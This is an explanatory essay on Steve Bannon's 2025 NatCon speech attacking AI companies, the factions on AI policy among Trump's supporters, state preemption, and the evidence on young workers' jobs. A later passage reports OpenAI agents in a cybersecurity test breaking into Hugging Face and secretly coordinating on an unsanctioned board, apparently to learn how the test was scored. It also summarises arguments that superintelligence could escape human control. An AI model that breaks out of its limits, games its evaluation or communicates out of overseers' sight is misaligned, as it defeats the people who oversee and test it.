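# Steve Bannon on AI and the tech right at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference

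## Bannon, the conference and the division among Trump's supporters over AI

Steve Bannon is an American political strategist and broadcaster who helped run Donald Trump's winning 2016 campaign and now hosts War Room, a daily political programme. On September 4, 2025, he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) in Washington, where he attacked the companies that build artificial intelligence and warned Trump against granting them "AI amnesty", his term for any measure that frees them from state law or from liability. Two months earlier, the Senate had voted on whether to stop the states from regulating AI. Trump's supporters are divided on that question, and Bannon has become the most vocal of those who want the states to keep that power.

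### Bannon and War Room

Bannon became chief executive of the Trump campaign in August 2016 and followed Trump into the White House as chief strategist, a job he left after seven months. He told Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, an interview for the broadcaster NPR, that he wanted no post in the second administration. (MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is the common name for Trump's movement.) He planned instead to exert influence through War Room, a programme that streams live video for four hours each weekday and two on Saturday. CJR, Columbia University's journalism review, put its following on the video site Rumble at a million in August 2024.

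Much of War Room is monologue and interview, but Bannon also gives his listeners tasks. He names a wavering Republican, gives out the office phone number and tells the audience, known as "the posse", what to demand. In April 2024, when he wanted House Speaker Mike Johnson removed, he told listeners to "pound in" calls to their congressman's local office, according to a transcript in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon tells listeners to call their representatives* (2024). Politicians who please the posse get airtime and help raising small donations.

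Two episodes from October 2023 give a fair idea of how well this works. The Irish Times' *Steve Bannon gleefully stoking chaos in the Republican Party* (2023) described weeks of planning between Bannon and Matt Gaetz, a Florida congressman, before Gaetz moved to depose the Speaker, Kevin McCarthy. The motion passed because the Republican majority was so thin that eight defectors were enough, and a loud minority has the most influence when the margin is that small. Bannon then campaigned for Jim Jordan to become the next Speaker, and War Room broadcast the phone number of Steve Womack, an Arkansas Republican who had hesitated. Listeners flooded Republican offices with calls, but Womack and 19 other Republicans still refused to vote for Jordan. Anchorage Daily News' *How conservative media figures helped fuel the GOP speaker chaos* (2023) treated that outcome as a sign of the tactic's limits.

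Bannon also aims his programme at Trump. He telephones the president only sparingly and mostly reaches him and his advisers through his broadcasts, according to a CNN report carried in February 2025 by KVIA, a Texas television station. "He watches the show," Bannon told Inskeep. Trump does not always agree with him. In the winter of 2024–25 Bannon fought Elon Musk over H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners and which Bannon thinks are unfair to workers born in the United States. Trump sided with Musk. Bannon said the matter was still open and kept supporting the president, and he has done the same over AI.

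### The National Conservatism Conference

NatCon is the main gathering of the nationalist right. The Edmund Burke Foundation has held it since 2019 under Yoram Hazony, an Israeli-American academic. National conservatives think the older Republican creed of free markets and limited government failed to protect the nation, the family and religion, and they are more willing than their predecessors to use state power to protect them. Stepman (2025), in *'National Conservatism' Has Changed the Direction of the Right*, made the economic part of this argument in terms Bannon could have used, arguing that cheaper goods were poor compensation for lost jobs and dying towns. Stepman sympathises with the movement and is married to a host of its podcast.

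The organisers counted the September 2025 meeting as their fifth and called it NatCon 5. They told the Washington Examiner that 1,253 people had registered, compared with 1,058 in 2024 and 688 in 2021 (*NatCon 2025 boasts record-breaking registrations in first conference following Trump's second victory*, 2025). Some who registered in 2025 may not have attended, and nobody outside the organisation seems to have checked the count. Even if everyone came, it was a small crowd by the standards of American politics.

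The conference is important because much of the administration takes part, so people who want to argue with it from the right can do so there. *National Conservatism Conference Promises Debate Amid Unity* (Devlin, 2025), published on the eve of the 2025 conference, reports that JD Vance, then a senator, spoke at NatCon in July 2024, five days before Trump chose him as running mate. It also lists as speakers at that meeting Scott Bessent, who became treasury secretary, Tom Homan, who took charge of border policy, and Stephen Miller, who became deputy chief of staff. Trump later made Miller White House chief of staff from November 9, 2026, according to *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026). "Our friends are in power," Hazony told the 2025 audience, and the speakers that year included serving officials such as Trump's budget director,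 Russell Vought, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence.

Bannon was also supposed to speak at the 2024 conference, but he was in prison from July to October 2024 for refusing to cooperate with the congressional investigation of Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Rachel Bovard, a board member of the Edmund Burke Foundation, took the stage alone and called him a political prisoner. Republican congressmen filled in as hosts of War Room, and at least one of the broadcasts came from a House office building.

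Before Bannon arrived in 2025, the organisers already knew that technology divided their guests. Devlin listed AI among the flashpoints, with Israel and the Jeffrey Epstein affair, and wrote of a Bannon wing and a Thiel wing. Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor, was among the first prominent technology figures to endorse Trump, in 2016, and has spoken at NatCon himself. He was listed as a speaker for 2025 until his staff said in August that he would not attend. Bovard, who credits both Bannon and Thiel as architects of the populist moment, doubted that the alliance would last, "because we value different things at our core". In her opening remarks at the conference she warned against "Silicon Valley disrupters" and against transhumanism, the use of technology to take people beyond their natural limits, so Bannon was not alone there in his hostility to Silicon Valley. In *Nationalists consolidate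 US right*, Weigel (2025) described American support for Israel, rather than AI, as the largest disagreement of the week.

Bannon was also critical of the movement behind the conference. On September 3, the day before his speech, he told Billot (2025), the newsroom editor of the British magazine UnHerd, that national conservatism "doesn't stand for anything" and that nobody had ever told him they were a national conservative. "These people aren't fighters," he said. "They have achieved nothing." He argued that neoconservatives, the Republicans who favour the use of American military power abroad, had seen Trump's voters turning against foreign wars and had built a respectable nationalism to contain them.

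The charge of having achieved nothing is hard to reconcile with the list of offices above, but the interview is a useful guide to where Bannon stands. He regards NatCon as a rival to his own movement and uses its platform when it suits him, so his remarks there about AI should not be taken as the conference's position.

### Four factions and a map with an author

Three labels recur in the dispute over AI. The tech right consists of technology investors and executives who back Trump and want fast growth with light regulation. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with few legal limits; Bannon uses the word as an insult and applies it to much of the tech right. Populists, including Bannon, put workers, borders and domestic industry first and distrust large companies. Bannon has long called the leaders of Silicon Valley "oligarchs", and he told Inskeep that they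 do not believe in self-government, an outlook he calls "techno-feudalism". In the same interview, though, he gave Musk credit for backing Trump in 2024 and for wanting to cut the federal bureaucracy.

Mitchell (2026) gives the fullest account of the camps in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, a January 2026 article for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell counted four coalitions competing for the president's attention. Bannon considered the accelerationists by far the strongest on paper. Among them he named Musk and David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He said the accelerationists had "deep roots" in the White House technology office, which he called captive to the "Broligarchs". Others whom Mitchell interviewed considered Marc Andreessen the leader. His investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had backed a $100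 million political fund that opposes strict AI safeguards. The fund was running advertisements in Texas and New York, which had both passed AI laws.

Mitchell contrasted them with three groups that have different worries. The populists fear for jobs and want to rebuild manufacturing. The pro-family coalition is concerned first with children, particularly the dangers of fake pornography made with AI and of chatbots that parents blame for a teenager's suicide. One of its spokesmen, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, wants religious Americans to have a formal voice in White House AI policy. The national security coalition fears China, and it clashed with the administration when Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell there.

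Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, would cut China off from American AI technology altogether, while Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants AI companies to answer to the public but fears that too much regulation would give China the lead. Accelerationists also make that argument about China.

Nobody knows how many voters support each camp. Tim Estes, the founder of AngelQ, a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, said that the three allied groups make up "80% plus" of Trump's base. Estes campaigns on the pro-family side, and Mitchell reported no poll to support the figure. Estes also said only that these voters are "not aligned" with the accelerationists, which is weaker than saying that they oppose them, so the 80 per cent would include a voter who cares about factory jobs and has never thought about AI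 law.

Mitchell's overall account of the four coalitions calls for similar care, because Bannon was one of her main sources, Andreessen Horowitz did not answer her request for comment, and nobody in the article defends acceleration. On the day it appeared, she explained the coalitions to Bannon on War Room, and he called the fight the most vicious he had seen in Washington (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). The divisions are real, since senators and officials have taken sides in public, but Bannon's side prefers to present them as one rich clique against everyone else.

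Some of the people on Bannon's list have since changed jobs. Sacks left his post in March 2026, when he had used up the 130 days he was allowed as a temporary government employee. According to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, he moved to the president's council of science advisers, which he co-chairs with Michael Kratsios and whose members include Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Donovan (2026) noted in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* that Kratsios still directed the White House technology office in the autumn of 2026. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser under Sacks and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, announced that he would leave at the end of June, according to a Reuters story published by ARY News as *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

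In October Trump put Jay Clayton, who had succeeded Gabbard as director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. It reports to the president and the chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Miller replaced Susie Wiles as chief of staff in November. The division over AI has continued despite these personnel changes. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, found that Bessent and Wiles were quietly encouraging some oversight of new models, while Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, remained wary of regulation.

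### Preemption

These camps have fought mostly over preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Texas, for example, bans the development and distribution of AI systems that produce deepfake child pornography. If Congress passed a statute leaving all regulation of AI to the federal government, Texas could no longer enforce that ban, even if Congress had not replaced it.

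A president cannot override state AI laws alone, so in his executive order of December 11, 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them, and told Sacks and Kratsios to recommend a preemption law for Congress to pass. Such a law could include strict rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, has proposed a single federal rulebook with protections for children and creative workers, and Estes thought that everyone in Trump's coalition except the Big Tech donors could accept it. Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism, values state laws and told Mitchell that states can "throw sand in the gears" and should impede the AI companies as much as possible. An accelerationist could argue that this obstruction is the reason to preempt state laws.

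## What Bannon said about AI on September 4, 2025

Bannon raised this dispute on the last day of NatCon, but his speech was mostly about China and only a small part of it was about AI. Reporters quoted just a few of his sentences about AI, and they did not all quote the same ones.

### The speech and its record

Bannon's speech was titled "Getting America First Done", and a video of it is on YouTube. PolitiQuote's *Steve Bannon* page links to the video and transcribes a passage from almost twenty minutes in, where Bannon calls for a "pivot to Asia". PolitiQuote indexes politicians' statements automatically, and its transcripts need checking. For example, another excerpt quotes Bannon as saying that the world is in "the Connecticut part" of a third world war, but he said "kinetic", meaning that the shooting had started.

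Two press reports quote Bannon's passage on AI. *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, Nguyen's September 2025 report for the technology site The Verge, quotes the longer version. The Washington Examiner's *Steve Bannon gives four recommendations to Trump at NatCon conference* quotes a shorter version and outlines the whole speech.

Bannon ranked Trump with George Washington and Abraham Lincoln as one of the country's three greatest leaders and gave him four pieces of advice. The first was to tighten sanctions on Iranian oil, which he said met 80 per cent of China's energy needs. That figure is far too high, since China gets more than half its energy from coal. It may have come from China's share of Iran's oil exports, most of which China buys.

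Next he told Trump to expel Chinese nationals, because their places in American universities and companies gave Beijing access to American expertise. "Send them all home tomorrow morning," he said. A month earlier Trump had announced that the country would accept 600,000 Chinese students. Third, Bannon told Trump to refuse what the AI companies were asking for. Last, he told him to stand firm on tariffs, which he thinks will rebuild the industrial Midwest.

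Three of these four are about China, which Bannon also connected to the AI companies. Stepman (2025), in *Bannon Urges Hard Decoupling From China, Calls It 'Existential' Threat*, reported him as saying that the United States had made a "Faustian pact" with China that enriched China and the "tech oligarchs" at the expense of ordinary Americans. By this account, Silicon Valley had already profited from one national mistake and was now asking Trump to make another. Bannon called Beijing the greatest external threat to the country and everything else a sideshow, and he wanted to separate the two economies "starting tomorrow morning".

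Most press coverage of the speech did not mention AI. Stepman's report, the fullest, has nothing on it. *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), also published by The Daily Signal, put Bannon under the heading of Asia and covered Josh Hawley and Rachel Bovard under the heading on the tech right. Parkin's *Britain is 'heading to a civil war'* (2025), for the British channel GB News, focused on Bannon's prediction that England was heading for civil war. Billot concentrated on Israel and mentioned the technology companies only in passing, as an attack on "broligarchs" such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

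### The passage on AI

In Nguyen's version, Bannon began by conceding that AI "could have tremendous upsides", but said Americans were looking into "a bottomless pit", a downside that nobody understands or can put into words. This is an argument from ignorance about the future. Bannon named no particular harm here, such as unemployment, surveillance or an AI system that people cannot stop, so no evidence could count against his argument. An accelerationist could reply that nobody understood the downside of electricity either. But Bannon's conclusion does not depend much on the size of the danger. He went on to ask who should make the decisions when the stakes are unknown, and he did not want Silicon Valley to make them.

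He also accused the companies of seeking a massive bailout from Washington. In the published quotations, he does not explain what money he had in mind, but he has criticized bailouts elsewhere. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, he traced the populist revolt to the financial crisis of 2008, when the government rescued the banks and, as he put it, "none were held accountable". Goldman Sachs, where he had once been a vice president, was one of the banks close to bankruptcy. The comparison between the banks and the technology companies is loose, since the largest technology companies were very profitable in 2025.

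Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis both use the phrase "AI amnesty", which refers to legal duties rather than public money. It suits a Republican audience, which knows "amnesty" as a hostile term for letting illegal immigrants stay.

Bannon compared this amnesty to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. If someone publishes a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but normally cannot sue Facebook. Supporters think websites could not host public discussion without the law. Critics think it let a few companies grow enormous without answering for the harm they caused. Bannon was warning Trump against giving AI companies similar protection at an equally early stage.

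The comparison with Section 230 is apt partly because that law also overrides conflicting state laws, which the reports leave out. This makes it a precedent for preemption as well as a shield against lawsuits. But Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's words. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own product, so a shield for them would go further than Section 230 was written to go. Congress could also override state AI laws and still let people sue. The slogan "AI amnesty" covers both preemption and a liability shield, so it is a poor guide to what a given bill would do.

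### Loyalty, autism and two versions of a sentence

Bannon then questioned whether the people building AI were loyal to the United States. He said he was not sure they were "even that dedicated" to the country, citing "weird people" who talked about "network systems" and thought of themselves as "a network and not really a country".

This is probably an allusion to the network state, an idea the investor Balaji Srinivasan set out in his 2022 book *The Network State*. Srinivasan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed that people with a common purpose should first form a community online, then raise money together and buy land in many places, and finally seek diplomatic recognition as a state. Members would owe allegiance to the network wherever they lived. Bannon did not name the book or its author in the lines Nguyen quoted, but his wording is close to the idea and hard to explain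 otherwise.

A nationalist would obviously object to a network state, because it treats citizenship as something to choose and to leave. But Srinivasan's book is weak evidence about the AI companies. He has admirers among technology investors, but Bannon offered nothing to show that the executives who run AI companies share the book's outlook.

He also described these people as "on the spectrum", meaning autistic, both as an insult and as a reason to keep them away from power. Being autistic has no bearing on someone's loyalty or judgment about AI, and he gave no argument that it does.

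The remark is missing from the Examiner's report. Nguyen quotes Bannon as saying that the last thing he wants is "a bunch of folks on the spectrum in Silicon Valley". Bannon then doubts their loyalty and restarts the sentence with "I don't want them making decisions for the American people." The Examiner quotes him as saying that the last thing he wants is "a bunch of folks in Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people", with no ellipsis to mark a cut. He may have said it twice, but the Examiner more likely tidied one sentence, since Nguyen's version has the false start of unscripted speech. The Examiner's version reads as a straightforward defence of self-government. In Nguyen's, Bannon makes the same defence but also shows contempt for the people he is talking about.

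None of the accounts of the speech has Bannon warning that AI will destroy jobs or using the word "accelerationist". The Washington Examiner reported that he did bring up jobs when arguing for tariffs, blaming Wall Street for moving American factories and jobs to China. Bannon may have said more about AI and work than reporters wrote down. He has warned on other occasions that AI will destroy jobs, but the coverage of September 4 gives no grounds for saying he did so in this speech.

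### The audience

Nguyen wrote that the crowd "burst into applause" at the line about Silicon Valley, and the Examiner also reported applause. Billot described a "sparse crowd", and The Daily Beast's *Steve Bannon Humiliated by Near-Empty Room for Weird Civil War Speech* described Bannon speaking to empty chairs in an enormous auditorium. Billot's account is the better evidence, because the Daily Beast item is a few lines long and relies on GB News and a post on X. More than 1,200 people had registered for the conference, but Bannon spoke at the end of its third day.

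The small audience clapped loudly for some of Bannon's remarks, but Billot noticed no reaction when he called Israel a sideshow and said that the real threat to it was in New York, where Zohran Mamdani was about to be elected mayor. The people who stayed to hear Bannon apparently agreed with him more about Silicon Valley than about Israel, which is somewhat useful to know because many of them worked in or near the administration.

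### The other speeches against AI

Several speakers had already discussed AI that week in far more detail than Bannon did. Nguyen counted nearly half of the conference's panels as explicitly about technology.

The warning about jobs came from Hawley, who spoke on the morning of the same day as Bannon. Hawley told the conference that AI would put millions of Americans out of work, starting with the country's 3.5 million truck drivers, and cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. "Only humans should drive cars and trucks," he said, and he wanted to reserve most other jobs for people too. He proposed requiring companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine and having the government inspect the most advanced AI systems. He also called for the full repeal of Section 230, so that people could sue, and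 for Congress to leave the states free to act in the meantime. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025), a press release, promoted the speech with the words "AI Threatens the Working Man".

Some of Hawley's proposals are more ambitious than practical. A ban on driverless vehicles would also forbid a technology that might save lives, and Hawley did not discuss that drawback. But he gave his listeners proposals they could debate, while Bannon, in the reported passage, asked only that Trump refuse.

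Much of Hawley's speech was about transhumanism, which he presented as an elite's contempt for ordinary people and their bodies. Bovard had made the same argument in the conference's opening speech, saying that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservative". She advised young men on the tech right who were curious about gene-edited babies to throw away their phones and "talk to more girls". A dissenting article in The American Conservative called transhumanism a fringe notion that made "a good enemy" for conservatives who had lacked one since the end of communism. That criticism applies to Bovard's speech and much of Hawley's. It doesn't undermine Bannon's point about who decides, because unelected executives could have too much power over AI without wanting to live forever. His point about loyalty is more vulnerable, since the network state is also a fringe notion.

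Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, went furthest. On a panel called "AI and the American Soul", he urged the movement to treat the developers of superintelligence as "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith". He argued that such systems might exterminate humanity and, if they didn't, would leave people jobless and dependent on welfare from the AI companies. That afternoon he repeated the attack from the floor, this time against Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. Miller said the industry saw human beings as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He is not a typical national conservative, as he has followed AI since his student days and belongs to the community of people who worry about its risks. Joe Allen interviewed him on War Room after the talk.

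Miller and Michael Toscano both attacked the claim that America must build AI quickly to beat China. Miller thought the two countries were racing towards the same cliff and could agree to stop. Toscano, who spoke on the same day as Bannon, said the government was telling families to "part ways with everything", including a happier future for their children, to win. He suggested that conservatives learn from the labour unions, which have long experience of new machines in the workplace, an idea with few precedents on the American right. Bannon also distrusted the AI companies, but he had just told the same conference that the contest with China mattered more than anything else, which is the reason the companies give for wanting few restrictions.

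### Dinner at the White House

That evening Trump hosted a dinner for the technology leaders Bannon had been warning him about, including Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the chief executives of Apple, Google and Microsoft. He began speaking at 7:08 p.m. in the State Dining Room, according to GovInfo, the government's online archive. In *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025), Trump called his guests a "high-IQ group" and said his administration was making it easy for them to get electricity and permits.

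Trump asked several of them how much they were going to invest in the United States. Zuckerberg, after some hesitation, said at least $600 billion through 2028. Tim Cook of Apple gave the same figure, Google offered $250 billion over two years, and Microsoft put its spending at up to $80 billion a year. The executives were trying to please a president in front of cameras, and their answers do not settle whether they are loyal to anything beyond their companies. But the answers fit poorly with the picture of an industry that thinks it has no country, and with the charge that it was asking for a bailout. The help Trump offered that night was with power, permits and tariffs. He said that companies building in the United States would escape a coming tariff on computer chips, and that Cook "would be in pretty good shape".

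Trump's remarks on jobs contrasted sharply with Hawley's speech that morning. Trump called the new data centres "palaces of genius" and promised employment figures "like our country has never seen before", though he admitted that the work was mostly in construction for now.

"That was not a good day, Mr. President," Bannon said on War Room on September 6. Raw Story (2025) reported his remarks alongside the programme's own clip. He complained of "50 demons around the table" and said that combining corporate and government power was destroying the country. He wanted to break up Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Walmart.

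Google was a source of resentment. After winning a monopoly case against the company, the Justice Department had asked a federal judge to make it sell its Chrome browser, and that week the judge had refused. At the dinner Trump congratulated Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on a "very good day" and blamed the lawsuit on Joe Biden, although Trump's first administration had filed it in 2020.

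Bannon blamed the dinner on "the people in the White House around President Trump", who had thought it a good idea. But Trump himself had hosted it, praised the guests and gone round the table asking how much they were investing.

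## Bannon's arguments on jobs, control and China

Bannon spent little time on AI at NatCon, but he has discussed it at greater length elsewhere, before and after the speech. His arguments concern the jobs of young Americans, control over AI and over the country, and the way AI companies invoke China. The argument about jobs has the most evidence.

### Jobs for people in their twenties

At a student conference at Harvard in 2025, Bannon told The Harvard Salient that "it's not the blue-collar jobs going away" but entry-level administrative and technical ones. He said the jobs people usually have in their twenties would be "gone very shortly". In January 2026 he repeated the argument to Mitchell, added managerial work to the list, and now said that AI "is blocking" young people from getting into a profession.

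Bannon points out that people enter most professions through junior jobs, usually in their twenties, and that AI can do much of the work in those jobs. He concludes that many young people will have no way to start a career. This assumes that employers will stop hiring juniors as a result, which he does not say. Hawley, by contrast, began his list of threatened workers at NatCon with truck drivers.

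*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025.

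Bannon's word "blocking" fits these findings well, because employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rose where they use it more as an aid. The three economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), suggests that AI is best at knowledge that people can write down and teach from textbooks, and weaker at what people learn through practice. New graduates have plenty of textbook knowledge but little practical knowledge.

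The findings give much less support to the prediction that jobs would be "gone very shortly". After three and a half years, the most exposed occupations still employed 89 young people for every 100 they had at the start. The gap was also much smaller among workers over 25, so "your 20s" is too broad. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 per cent.

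Brynjolfsson and colleagues also do not say that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has established how large a part.

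Researchers elsewhere have found a similar pattern. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes other studies of weaker hiring among young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. In France, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, which reduces the need for new hires. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms.

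The Canadian evidence is mixed. According to official figures, employment generally grew in both AI-exposed and other jobs between November 2022 and December 2025, although the number of coding professionals under 30 stagnated. Bank of Canada researchers found that the gap in job-finding rates between the unemployed workers most and least exposed to AI widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. People in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to lose or leave them, so employment can grow even while people struggle to find a first job.

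At a Washington summit on July 23, 2025, David Friedberg, a venture capitalist who hosts the All-In podcast with David Sacks, made the industry's case against this view. He said that AI was "not destroying jobs" and that the media were ignoring "immense job creation underway" (Goldman, 2025, *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*). He was right that there was no general collapse in employment. But job growth elsewhere is little help to a graduate who wants an office job, and the gap for young workers has widened since he spoke.

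Other people in the industry agree with Bannon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the same prediction about entry-level office jobs that Hawley cited at NatCon. Jon Stokes, a co-founder of an AI company, pointed out in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* that Amodei has a financial reason to think so, since a company that could replace all workers could sell to every employer. Stokes doubted that AI would take all jobs soon, but he said his own company had stopped hiring software developers below the most senior grades because AI did the work of whole teams of juniors and nobody had time to train beginners. He had no answer for who would replace the senior developers when they retired.

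Shyam Sankar of Palantir thinks workers should welcome AI. He defended it at NatCon as a tool for Americans "getting busy rolling up their sleeves". In an article for Fox News in early 2026, he called the story of job losses a ploy to attract investors and attention, and said that AI could make a worker 50 times more productive. He gave the example of an intensive-care nurse who used it to spend more time with patients. Brynjolfsson's finding about jobs in which AI assists people partly supports him, particularly for experienced workers. But an experienced nurse already has judgment that AI can assist, and Bannon is worried about people who have not yet had the chance to develop it.

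Sankar also wants workers to share the gains through pay and equity. He acknowledges that American wages stopped keeping up with productivity in the 1970s and blames policy. But he proposes no rule requiring employers to share the gains this time.

Past experience supports the optimists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people kept working and their wages rose through earlier waves of technology, because human abilities are so general that people could move to other work. Geoffrey Miller argued in his NatCon talk that this would not happen again (geoffreymiller, 2025, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*). If AI can learn any job faster than a person can, Miller said, it will also get the new jobs that economic growth creates. His argument is about AI that matches people at everything, so a few years of payroll records cannot settle it.

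Bannon told Mitchell that fear of losing jobs to AI was a major reason for Trump's falling support among Generation Z, which is now entering the workforce. Mitchell reported that Trump's approval among these voters had dropped 42 points in a year, but that figure does not show why they changed their minds.

### Two fears about control

People who worry about losing control to AI may mean that nobody will be able to direct or stop AI systems, or that citizens will lose power to the few people who own the systems. One could happen without the other, since perfectly obedient AI could still make its owners far too powerful, while AI that nobody can direct would endanger its owners too.

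Bannon talks mostly about the owners of AI systems. At NatCon, he complained about who makes decisions for Americans. On War Room on November 6, 2025, he mocked the industry's leaders as "boy geniuses" who were "completely and totally incompetent" outside a narrow area of technology, according to a transcript in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”*. In a December interview with Stokes, he asked whether the "tech bros" or the American people were going to "run the deal". These objections would still apply if AI systems did exactly what their owners told them to do.

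In the same interview, however, Bannon said that "we are summoning the demon". Stokes took him to mean superintelligence that escapes human control, the danger that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to improve itself would soon surpass people and could wipe them out while pursuing some unrelated goal. Bannon himself gave a religious explanation, saying that human beings are made in God's image and that "man" was now trying to do God's work. This may persuade a Christian that the project is wrong, but it is irrelevant to whether engineers could control the result. Stokes, who is a Christian and does not believe in superintelligence, compared such talk to ghost stories around a campfire.

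Miller gave the NatCon audience better reasons to worry about whether people can control AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train a language model on trillions of fragments of text, which produces over a trillion numerical settings. Miller calculated that reading these settings aloud would take 130,000 years. He argued that nobody understands how they produce the model's behaviour or how to make it reliably serve human interests. He put the chance that superintelligence would lead to human extinction at well over 50 per cent. This is his personal judgment, and many people who accept the rest of his account would give a much lower figure.

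This fear became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. The break-in is good evidence that developers cannot reliably keep agents within their instructions, but much weaker evidence that people will become unable to stop them, since OpenAI was still able to pause training afterwards.

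Bannon told Stokes that AI is also irreversible: "You can't unwind this." His appeal to self-government makes sense only if that is not yet true and the American people can still choose a different course.

His views on human enhancement don't fit neatly under either fear. At Harvard, he used "singularity" to describe AI, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and chip design converging on "enhanced homo sapiens". The word usually means the point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow or predict it. Bannon said that parents would have to decide within five or ten years whether to enhance their children. He cited Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink puts chips in people's brains.

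Bannon expected at least a third of the population to accept enhancement. Even if only 10 per cent accepted it at first, he thought the number would soon reach 30 per cent, because parents with religious objections would worry about their children missing out. The percentages are guesses, but the reasoning is sound enough. If a few families buy an advantage in competing for university places or jobs, others have to buy it too or fall behind, and everyone may end up worse off than if nobody had started. People would lose some of their freedom to refuse, even if the machines were perfectly obedient and many companies competed. Bannon thought this would require "some regulatory apparatus".

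The two fears about control can also lead to opposite remedies. Breaking up the largest companies would spread power, but it could leave the government with more developers to watch. Restricting advanced AI to a few closely supervised companies might make it safer, but it would give those companies even more power. Stokes noted that the big AI companies already warn of the dangers of advanced AI and present themselves as the only ones fit to handle it. Bannon's talk of demons could help them make that case.

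Sankar rejects the idea that AI will take control. He wrote in the Fox News article that AI cannot decide to oppress anyone, and that people will build tools that either protect civil liberties or erode them. This is too simple a description of agents that broke out of a test, but it is a good warning against treating the future as settled. It also makes Bannon's question about the owners more pressing, because if people decide what AI does, it matters who those people are. Sankar wants nurses, technicians and other front-line workers to shape how AI is used, while his own company sells it to governments and large businesses.

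Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, made a more cautious case for technology on a NatCon panel about the family. He opened his remarks, published by the Foundation for American Innovation as *Coming in for a Landing* (2025), by arguing that people have children because they expect the future to be better than the present. A movement that cares about families therefore needs a future worth hoping for. But he warned that the bright future he envisioned was "fragile" and that "a tiny error" could ruin it, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*.

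Ball has explained elsewhere why this makes him wary of regulation. He told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI, that not every technological revolution had been good for people, and that hunter-gatherers had lived better than the farmers who came after them. He worried most that people would "lock" themselves into a bad arrangement and bring about the future they were trying to avoid. This is a strong reply to Bannon's "bottomless pit", because people who don't understand a danger can't know which law would prevent it, and a bad law can be hard to repeal. Bannon's best answer is that Section 230, an early decision to leave companies alone, also proved hard to undo. Ball shares some of the populists' economic worries. He fears that AI could upset the balance between workers and the owners of capital, even if the economy grows.

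### The race with China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it slows American companies while Chinese companies keep working, and that the country that leads in AI will gain great economic and military power. At the July 2025 summit, Sacks called the consequences of losing the race "unthinkable". Goldman reported that JD Vance told the same audience that if Americans "regulate ourselves to death", they should blame their own leaders.

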